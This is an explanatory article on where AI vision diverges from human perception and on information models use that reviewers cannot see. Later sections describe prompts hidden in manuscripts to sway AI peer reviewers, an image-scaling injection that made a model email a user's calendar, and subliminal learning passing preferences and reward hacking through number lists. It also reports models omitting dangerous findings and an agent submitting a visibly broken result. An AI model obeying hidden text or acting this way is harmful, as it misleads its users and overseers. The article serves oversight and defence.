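Accuracy alone cannot show whether a person and a model see things the same way. Two observers who each get 90% of pictures right might fail on the same tenth or on different tenths. *Error consistency*, written κ, measures how far two observers err on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

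Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which the observers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share to expect if their errors are unrelated. For observers with accuracies $a$ and $b$,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Suppose a reviewer and a model each name 90 out of 100 pictures correctly. The agreement expected by chance is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If they are both right or both wrong on 88 pictures, then $\kappa = (0.88 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.33$. They share four errors, whereas unrelated errors would overlap on only one picture on average.

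| Errors in common, out of 10 each | Observed agreement | κ | Model errors that the reviewer would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows why κ matters to an overseer. Even a careful reviewer who judges every picture independently can't correct the errors they share with the model. But a low κ is also a problem, because the model then fails on pictures that look easy to the reviewer, who has little idea which answers to check.

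κ also ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a silhouette of a cat a bear and the model calls it a dog, κ counts this as agreement, although a reviewer comparing the two answers would notice that they differ.

### Grouping colours and shapes

People group what they see without trying. Dots of one colour in a chart look like a set, and a filled outline looks like an object. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested whether models do the same, using tasks for which earlier studies had already published human data. Their 45 models included 23 commercial ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, seven open vision-language models and 15 image *encoders*, which turn a picture into numbers but don't answer in words. The models had to:

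- name the object in a black silhouette, choosing from 16 categories (80 pictures);
- pick the odd one out of three chart colours (120 sets);
- count the colours in a scatterplot (40 plots);
- pick the odd one out of three photographed objects (500 sets).

κ is available only for the silhouettes, which had both a correct label and a record of how each of ten people had answered. The ten people were right 71.9% of the time, and the average κ between two of them was 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those were as consistent with people in their errors as people were with each other: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human level.

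People varied widely around the average. Individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 84%, so the best person did about as well as the best models. κ between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so a model well below the average may still resemble a particular reviewer more closely than a colleague does.

Newer models were not steadily more human-like.

| Model | Accuracy on silhouettes | κ with people |
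|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.2% | 0.460 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.478 |

With only 80 pictures, the accuracies are uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, so the small differences in that column mean little. The changes in κ are larger, with increases for some developers and decreases for others.

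Accuracy and κ can come apart because κ depends on which pictures a model gets right. Let $m$ be 1 when the model is right about a picture and 0 when it is wrong, and let $p$ be the share of people who are right about it. Athreya and Malladi show that

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m,p)}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The covariance is high when the model succeeds on pictures that people find easy and fails on those they find hard. A model that learns to solve the hard pictures becomes more accurate but less similar to people. This makes it more useful for catching human mistakes, but makes it harder for people to predict where it will fail.

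How closely a model matches people on one grouping task does little to predict how closely it matches them on the others. The researchers ranked the models on each task, and the correlations between the rankings fell between 0.15 and 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes but chose the same odd-one-out colour as people only 54% of the time. GPT-5 Nano, a small model with ordinary results on silhouettes, chose the same colour as people 71% of the time. On photographed objects, the best model matched people's usual choice 56% of the time, compared with 39% for always picking the same position.

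A single update can also greatly change a model's abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 miscounted the colours in all 40 scatterplots, while Claude Sonnet 5 got 70% right. A reviewer who has learned which charts an agent misreads may have to relearn this after the next release. But none of the test images was a complete chart with axes and a legend, so the percentages don't directly measure how well an agent reads a sales report.

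### Shape, texture and familiarity

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a larger test of shape recognition in the journal *iScience*. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that they compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some pictures into black silhouettes and reduced others to a texture, such as fur with no outline. They filled the frame of others with many small objects, which kept the objects' inner detail but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and all did worse than people when only the silhouette remained. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* reports that AI sometimes mistook altered pictures for crossword puzzles.

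This seems to contradict the result that 34 of 45 models beat people on silhouettes, but differences between the tests could explain the discrepancy. Athreya and Malladi's commercial models chose from a printed list of 16 objects, and the encoders used a simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to other silhouettes. Choosing among 48 categories is harder, and the two studies also used different pictures and participants. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a model is good or bad at shapes in general.

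He's team attributes the weakness to networks relying on local details and textures, whereas people prioritise overall shape. Many earlier experiments support this, but they often make shape and texture compete, for example by giving a cat elephant skin and asking what the picture shows. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* objects that such tests measure only which cue a network favours, since a network that is excellent at using both could still answer "elephant". *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) adds that many tests use only an object's outer contour, although shading and inner contours also convey its shape. A silhouette removes both, so a network that fails on silhouettes may recognise shapes better in ordinary photographs.

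Familiarity also matters. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether the second was a rotation of the first. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Pictures | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| Sketches of familiar objects | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 75.6% | 76.9% |

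The errors were mostly missed matches. GPT-5.2 recognised only 53% of rotated letters in Times New Roman, although it rarely accepted a wrong letter. Models did better when asked whether two pictures showed the same object. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise what a thing is and infer the match from its name, without working through the geometry. An agent could therefore seem to understand rotation when sorting holiday photographs but fail on unfamiliar symbols in a scanned wiring diagram.

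How models represent colour also depends on their training. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared 11 image encoders with a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which a colour can be partly red and partly grey. Encoders trained by filling in missing parts of pictures matched these gradations best, with a correlation of about 0.67, while no other encoder exceeded 0.58. The output of encoders trained on captioned pictures revealed the colour of the main object 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the colour of the background. If the same holds for screenshots, which Igali and Shamoi did not test, an agent could register a green button more reliably than the red banner behind it.

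#### An illusion that only people see

After watching steady motion in one direction, people see a stationary object as slightly displaced in the opposite direction. Elizaveta Yakubovskaya, Kohitij Kar and colleagues at York University used this illusion to compare people, macaques and vision networks. According to Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), people reported the shift, and the position signals in a high-level area of the macaques' visual cortex shifted in the same direction. The networks' internal record of the position did not change.

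This difference is real but unsurprising, because the networks largely process each picture on its own, so what came before has little chance to influence them. The networks are also right here, since the object hasn't moved. The researchers regard the illusion as a by-product of useful processing in the brain, and argue that AI systems working alongside people should have something like it. If an overseer who has been watching a page scroll disagrees slightly with an agent about where a button is, the overseer may be the one who is wrong.

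### The visual exams of 2026

In 2026, several groups published tests made of questions that people find easy. The best model on each test scored between 10.6% and 65.6%, partly because the tests use different tasks and scoring methods.

#### Looking more than once

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, made pictures that nobody can take in at a glance. The tasks include following one rope through a tangle, counting separate fields in an aerial view and comparing outlines in two panels. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 pictures, taking about half a minute on each. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

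More reasoning hardly helped. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4%, the same as it scored without the picture. At its highest reasoning setting, it answered seven more questions correctly but cost nearly a hundred times as much per question.

The models' mistakes followed patterns that an overseer could learn:

- When counting, they reported too few items, and missed a larger share as the true number grew.
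- When tracing a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two.
- When comparing two panels, they tended to answer that nothing had changed.

The last habit can make a model's answer nearly uninformative. At its highest setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash missed 90% of real differences and reported a difference in 12% of identical cases. It therefore answered "same" about as often when there was a difference (90%) as when there was none (88%). If a reviewer asks such a model whether two versions of a floor plan match, a "yes" is almost no evidence that they do.

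Letting the models write and run image-processing code raised the best score to 50.6%, for an agent based on Claude Fable 5. These agents took 12 to 15 minutes per picture and often failed to detect when their code had gone wrong. In one case, the line traced by the code jumped onto a crossing strand and stopped early. The agent submitted the route anyway, although a person could have seen the mistake at a glance in the picture the agent had just drawn.

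The scores exaggerate the gap in some ways. Each task had only five pictures, all made by an image generator, and an answer of 11 instead of 12 received no credit. The models are also from the first half of 2026, and developers have since replaced them.

#### Reading what a scene implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car could fit between two parked ones, or why somebody stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra answered 53.6% correctly. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so it wasn't getting most of its answers from the wording alone.

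The test covers successive releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so its results are some of the best evidence on whether the gap is closing.

| Models, from older to newer | Scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.0%, 31.2%, 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | 23.5%, 30.5%, 44.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 34.5%, 40.8% |
| Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | 32.6%, 31.9%, 39.8%, 41.6% |
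| Muse Spark 1.2, 1.3 | 24.5%, 37.4% |

The margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so some of the small changes could be due to chance, but every series improved overall. At this pace, the gap on these questions may soon close. Part of the gap also exists because the researchers kept only questions on which every reviewer agreed about the answer, which guarantees that people do well.

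To test intuition rather than eyesight, Guo and colleagues left out questions that a sharp close-up would answer. Even so, 53% of the 8,573 wrong answers they sorted by cause came from misjudging something visible, such as an object's size or which way it faced. Another 41% came from failing to infer something hidden, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% came from faulty reasoning from correct facts. An agent's written reasoning may therefore look sound to a reviewer who doesn't check its premises against the picture.

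The models also tended to fail in the same way. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of those models did so for the same reason. So agreement between two models is weak evidence that either has interpreted a scene correctly.

#### Right once, or right every time

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about things like counting, colours, lettering and crossing lines, each of which three people independently answered correctly. Of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, with 65.6%. Counting was among the hardest skills. GPT-6 Astra again scored highest on it, with 27.5%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7%. On colour, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.2%.

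These figures are generous because a model got credit if any one of three tries was right, whereas an agent usually acts on its first reading. Each solved question had between one and three correct tries, so GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy on a single try at a counting question must lie between 9.2% and 27.5%. But the test is also harsh, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. A score of 65.6% therefore doesn't mean that the model misreads a third of what it sees in everyday use.

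An agent often has to read many screens in a row, so even a low error rate adds up. Suppose it reads each screen correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It then reads twenty screens in a row correctly only $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$ of the time, although a reviewer who spot-checks one screen will usually find nothing wrong.

Together, the exams show fairly clearly that models are improving fast, but that even the best still fail many visual questions that people find easy. Many of the errors are in counting, tracing, comparing and judging size. People do these tasks so easily that they may not think to check a model's work on them.

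### What models leave out of their reports

A model may also fail to mention something it could have reported. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) compares this with *inattentional blindness*, in which people concentrating on one thing miss another in plain sight. In an experiment Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching a lung scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added, though many of them had looked straight at it.

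Shin wrote 64 descriptions of scans that contained both a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Each model received each description with different instructions. Let $R_{\text{open}}$ be 1 if the model mentions the dangerous finding when asked for everything important, and $R_{\text{task}}$ be 1 if it does so when asked about the nodule. The gap is

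$$R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{task}},$$

averaged over the cases where $R_{\text{open}} = 1$. This restriction matters because it excludes anything the model was unable to recognise in the first place.

All four models reported almost every dangerous finding when asked for everything important. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned 8% of those findings, GPT-4o mini 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 53%.

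A similar test used real chest images with a star or a faint disc added. The models reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases when asked to describe everything they saw. When asked to count pairs of ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time.

One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that the same is true of people who miss the gorilla because somebody told them to look for nodules. This reply is more convincing for some conditions than others. When Shin told the models to report the nodule and mention nothing else, they left out every other finding, which shows obedience but is little evidence about perception. The omissions are more worrying when Shin asked for a detailed work-up, because that request didn't exclude anything. Even then, a model may have registered a finding internally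 without reporting it.

The effect also varied across the seven models in the full study, from minimal to complete, and one leading model kept reporting hazards whatever the task. GPT-4o, which had some of the worst results, is now an old model. In a further test, a second process, using an open question about what else mattered, recovered all the omitted findings in 24 cases.

Overseers can be misled if they assume that anything a report doesn't mention wasn't there. An agent asked to find the cheapest phone plan might leave a two-year contract out of its summary, even though it would have mentioned the contract if asked about the plan in general. Shin points out that people who trust an automated system tend to check it less closely, so the reviewer may also miss something the model leaves out, even when it is clearly visible in the saved screenshot.

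### Where models see as well as people, or better

Other research finds close agreement between people and models. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) showed several vision-language models photographs of 360 rocks and had them rate the similarity of all 64,620 possible pairs from 1 to 9. The researchers then used a standard method to place each rock as a point in an eight-dimensional space, so that rocks with similar ratings lay close together. They did the same with people's ratings, and rotated and stretched the models' spaces to see how well they matched the human one.

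GPT-4o's results correlated strongly with the human dimensions for lightness (0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86). Its weakest correlation was 0.32, for how red or green a rock was. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 0.75 on that dimension.

Sanders and colleagues then used the spaces to predict how people sort rocks into types. They assumed that a person compares a new rock with remembered examples, and that similarity falls with the distance $d$ between them as $e^{-cd}$, where $c$ is a constant. The more similar a rock is to the examples of one type, the more likely the person is to choose that type. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's choices better than the space from people's own ratings.

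A model could describe human perception better than people's own judgments do, probably because the human judgments were noisy. Most pairs had ratings from only one or two people, while a model rates every pair in much the same way. The result is good evidence that the models pick up the same visual properties as people, but weaker evidence that they give these properties the same importance, because the researchers rescaled each dimension to fit. A model can have much the same information as a reviewer and still base its decision on a different part of it.

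On some tasks models are more accurate than people. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed a scene, described how an object would move and asked about the result, such as which of two objects a cup would be closer to after moving a certain number of centimetres to the left. The table gives results for photographs of real tabletops, with both models at their highest reasoning setting.

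| Question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object will be closer? | 87.8% | 93.5% | 90.9% |
| Will it be within a certain distance? | 81.0% | 88.6% | 87.2% |
| How many objects will be nearby? | 63.5% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Will it be nearer the camera than another object? | 70.4% | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| All questions | 77.2% | 89.9% | 88.9% |

In simulated rooms, people scored 64.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2%, which is a reason for caution about the first result. The simulations provided the exact position of every object. For the real photographs, Liu and colleagues had to estimate positions with other AI software, so a person who judged a distance correctly could be marked wrong if the software's estimate was wrong. They reduced this risk by dropping close calls and reviewing the test questions by hand. The descriptions also gave distances in centimetres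 and the width of a landmark for scale, which suits a system that is good at arithmetic.

Even with these reservations, an overseer can't assume their own reading is better. On the question of which object will be nearer the camera, which has two possible answers, GPT-6 Astra was right 83% of the time and people 70%. If their errors are independent, the model is right and the person wrong in $0.833 \times 0.296 \approx 25\%$ of cases, and the reverse is true in $0.167 \times 0.704 \approx 12\%$, so when the two disagree, the model is right about two times out of three. A reviewer who overruled the model at every disagreement would lower the accuracy of final decisions from 83% to 70%. On the active-vision exam, doing the same would have raised accuracy from about 10% to 96%.

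## Reported cases of models using information their reviewers could not see

Looking at a picture again doesn't help a reviewer who disagrees with a model if the model is using information the reviewer can't perceive. Models have used such information from X-rays, training data, scientific manuscripts and the screens of commercial AI products.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. But earlier studies had found that AI systems given only chest X-rays were less accurate for some racial groups than for others. To look for an explanation, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image networks to predict patients' self-reported race.

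They measured success by the *AUC* (area under the curve). Suppose someone picks at random one X-ray from a Black patient and one from a patient who isn't Black. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the first X-ray the higher score for "Black". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| New chest X-rays from the collection it had trained on | 0.97–0.99 |
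| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans from a different collection | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| No image, only facts such as age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64–0.65 |

The prediction still worked on heavily degraded images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for chest X-rays of 160×160 pixels and was better than chance even at 4×4. Predictions from one ninth of the image were usually almost as good as predictions from the whole. Some networks received only the finest detail and still did well, although the radiologists on the team could not recognise the filtered images as X-rays.

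*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim that experts can't identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which had previously rested on professional opinion. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest images, judged 480 X-rays and did only marginally better at identifying race than random guessing. A simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients using information from a model that had never been trained on race labels.

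Hospitals normally use models to find disease, not to predict race. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the same study, the researchers therefore took a network trained to detect disease and replaced only its last layer, training the new one to predict race. The network then predicted race with an AUC of 0.86. The researchers concluded that human oversight is "of limited use" here, because a radiologist looking at the same X-rays could not tell whether a model was using race to make its diagnoses.

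#### What the signal is

Gichoya and colleagues could not find the information the models were using. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, made little difference, and no region of the body was consistently responsible. Training on data with an equal distribution of diseases did lower the AUC considerably, to 0.75.

Later work suggests that part of the signal has little to do with anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that the number of pixels at each brightness is enough to predict race better than chance, and that the position from which the X-ray was taken contributes a lot. *RadDiff* (2026) used an AI system to describe the differences between X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled "White" and "Asian". Many of the differences involved medical devices, such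 as the position of a tube's tip, and probably reflect how hospitals treat patients. These differences suggest what the classifier relied on, but it may have used something else to sort the X-rays.

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, by contrast, models using heart ultrasounds predicted age and sex well at new hospitals but predicted race poorly. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other patient characteristics that vary with it. The signal in X-rays may also be a mixture of such characteristics. If so, there may be no single feature that a radiologist could learn to see.

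Removing the race signal from chest X-rays is also hard. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. On images from another hospital, this lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis, but on images from the original hospital it didn't reduce the race signal at all.

#### Whether diagnostic models use it

A model can contain information about race without its diagnoses depending on it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested for this dependence. If $X$ is the list of numbers that a network produces for an X-ray, and $\hat{X}(a)$ is the part of it that a linear formula can predict from a patient characteristic $a$, they measured

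$$\text{AUC}(X) - \text{AUC}\big(X - \hat{X}(a)\big),$$

which is how much worse a classifier gets at finding disease when it has to do without that part.

Race was easy to predict from the networks, with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered the AUC for disease by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.774), yet removing it lowered the disease AUC by 0.018, twelve times as much. The removal was incomplete, since a more flexible classifier could still recover race from what remained. A second method, which also removed more complicated traces, again ranked race near the bottom of the characteristics it tested.

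This is reassuring about one mechanism, but in the same study the models' accuracy still differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, far more than the effect of removing race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, however, concludes that models do use characteristics such as race as shortcuts and that this leads to unfair results. Corrections narrowed the differences on data like the training data, but the improvement didn't carry over to new settings.

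Some of the unfairness may arise after a diagnostic model has scored each X-ray, when the hospital treats scores above some threshold as positive. If one group's scores run slightly higher, that group gets more false alarms, even if the model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no statistically significant racial difference in how well any of them separated sick from healthy patients. But at a shared threshold, false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease, and in 54 models at the other, typically by 6 per 100.

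A radiologist checking one X-ray at a time would see only an occasional false alarm. Finding the pattern requires counting errors separately for each racial group, which in turn requires a record of patients' race. Gichoya and colleagues recommended such audits, and Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

### Preferences passed on through lists of numbers

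Developers often train a *student* model to imitate the outputs of a *teacher* model. People can read these outputs first and remove anything undesirable. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that appears to have nothing to do with them, and called this *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the basic experiment and repeat it:

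1. Tell the teacher that it loves a particular animal, such as pandas.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

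Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and found that the student model could pick up a tendency to misbehave as well as a fondness for an animal.

The replication worked, but the results varied by model and by preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues added politicians to the test. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Gemma, a Google model, showed a smaller effect, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none. Training sometimes had the opposite effect. Qwen, for example, became less likely to name elephants after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured them. The researchers could not repeat the original experiments on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offers the necessary training service.

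Every digit in these lists is visible, unlike the signal in an X-ray, but the digits mean nothing to a reader. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving model's lists from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53.

#### Why a shared starting point matters

The explanation that Cloud and colleagues offered depends on the teacher and student starting as the same model. A simplified version takes a few lines. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\delta$, which includes whatever makes the teacher love pandas. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights, so that the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$. If the student takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

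$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the prompts are about. This doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular preference. It also gives no reason to expect transfer between models that started with different weights, because the same weight change can have quite different effects in each.

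Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires a shared start in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many small students on numbers from different teachers and counted how many developed a stronger preference than every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
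| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are well above chance, so unrelated models can also pass on preferences, though usually much more weakly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another openly available model. That study tested only three animals and could easily have missed an effect that appears in a minority of runs.

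It is less clear how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect occurred with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original weights, but disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights of a much smaller model. The result also depended on the instructions that accompanied each question. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. An overseer who tested the student without those instructions could easily miss the effect.

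#### Better ways to look

Reading the data line by line is hopeless, but statistics on the whole dataset may reveal more. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number occurred. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in another. A slight excess of some numbers is useless for judging a single list but could show up across 10,000 lists. Spotting it would require a comparison set from a teacher without the preference, which someone who just downloads a dataset doesn't have.

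Reviewers may have a better chance of finding the trait by examining the student model than its training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect by questioning students, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the trait from the changes in a student's weights, without access to the data.

The animals are a convenient test, but more serious traits can also pass through numbers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model cheated at a game by hacking it, and students trained only on numbers from that teacher attempted to hack in 58.3% of episodes. Researchers gave the teachers their traits on purpose in all of these experiments. The experiments show that a careful reading of training data can miss something important, but they are not cases of this happening at a company.

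### Hidden text in manuscripts

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions in manuscripts they posted on arXiv, a site for sharing papers before publication. A human reader would not see the instructions, but an AI system asked to review the manuscript would receive them with the rest of the text.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 manuscripts containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Some instructions asked for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation. Some people defended the instructions as traps for reviewers who were using AI against the rules. The paper rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, and a trap doesn't need to ask for praise. The total number of such manuscripts is unknown, because authors could have hidden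 instructions in the version they sent for review and removed them before posting the paper.

Publishers had no common rule on AI in peer review. Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. According to the blog post *Prompt injection in peer review*, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) now forbids authors to hide instructions and can reject all of an offender's papers.

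#### The organisers do the same

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers then hid instructions of their own. One group of reviewers could use AI for help with understanding papers and polishing reviews, while another had agreed not to use it at all. To check on the second group, the organisers added hidden text to every submitted paper, telling any AI system that read it to include two particular phrases in its review.

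They drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs. If an honest reviewer happens to use 20 phrases from the list, those form 190 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the paper's pair is about 1 in 76 million. The conference had roughly 80,000 reviews, so if a match requires both phrases, honest reviewers should almost never produce one. People also checked each match by hand, in case a reviewer was merely pointing out the hidden text.

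The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. They removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers connected with the reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The true number of violations was probably higher, because the method was public for almost the whole review period and models did not always follow the hidden instruction, though most leading models did so more than 80% of the time in advance tests. The method mainly caught people who gave the paper to an AI system and pasted in the answer. They submitted reviews containing phrases whose origin they didn't know and could not have found by reading the paper on screen.

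NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used hidden instructions later in 2026 to detect reviewers who had uploaded papers to chatbots. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers there, but Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing eight papers for NeurIPS, objected that the practice treats reviewers as suspects.

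Auer had converted a paper to another file format, which made the hidden text visible. Auer assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper, changing course only after finding the same thing in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss it online. The organisers have since told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise the authors. A reviewer who sees what the model receives can still draw the wrong conclusion, because the text doesn't reveal who wrote it or why.

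Marking every paper at ICML created another problem, because reviewers who were allowed to use AI also received marked papers. The organisers took no action against them, but their AI systems were receiving an instruction that the reviewers hadn't given and probably didn't know about. Two harmless phrases would do little damage to a review, but the method works only because AI systems tend to obey text that their users can't see. The hidden text in the 18 manuscripts was meant to exploit the same weakness.

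### One image on the screen, another in the model

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, a 2025 report by the security company Trail of Bits, found that several AI products, including some of Google's, shrank large images before passing them to the model, and that the smaller copy could contain instructions not visible in the original.

Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers, displayed the full-size image as though it were what the model had received. A developer trying to work out why the model was behaving oddly would have seen nothing wrong with the picture on the screen. Google's command-line tool for Gemini showed no preview, which was less misleading but no more helpful to the user.

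The reduction was routine, but it was a mistake to let people think they were seeing the model's input. That impression could mislead a developer investigating an ordinary error, even if nobody attacked these products.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images so they don't need to be shrunk, or else showing users a preview of what the model will receive. It also recommends requiring the user's explicit agreement before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Its report doesn't mention any response from Google or the other vendors.

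Such a confirmation could help even without a preview. In the researchers' demonstration, the model sent the contents of a user's calendar to someone else's email address, and the set-up approved the action automatically. If the tool had asked first, the user could have refused simply because they had never asked to send anyone their calendar. But if it had only shown the picture again and asked whether to continue, the user would have been asked to approve the wrong image.

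### How often this happens

The gap matters outside the laboratory. Conferences have rejected papers over text that readers couldn't see, and products used by the public have shown people one image while the model processed another. Diagnostic models can encode information about race that experienced radiologists can't see, although researchers dispute how much the models' diagnoses depend on it.

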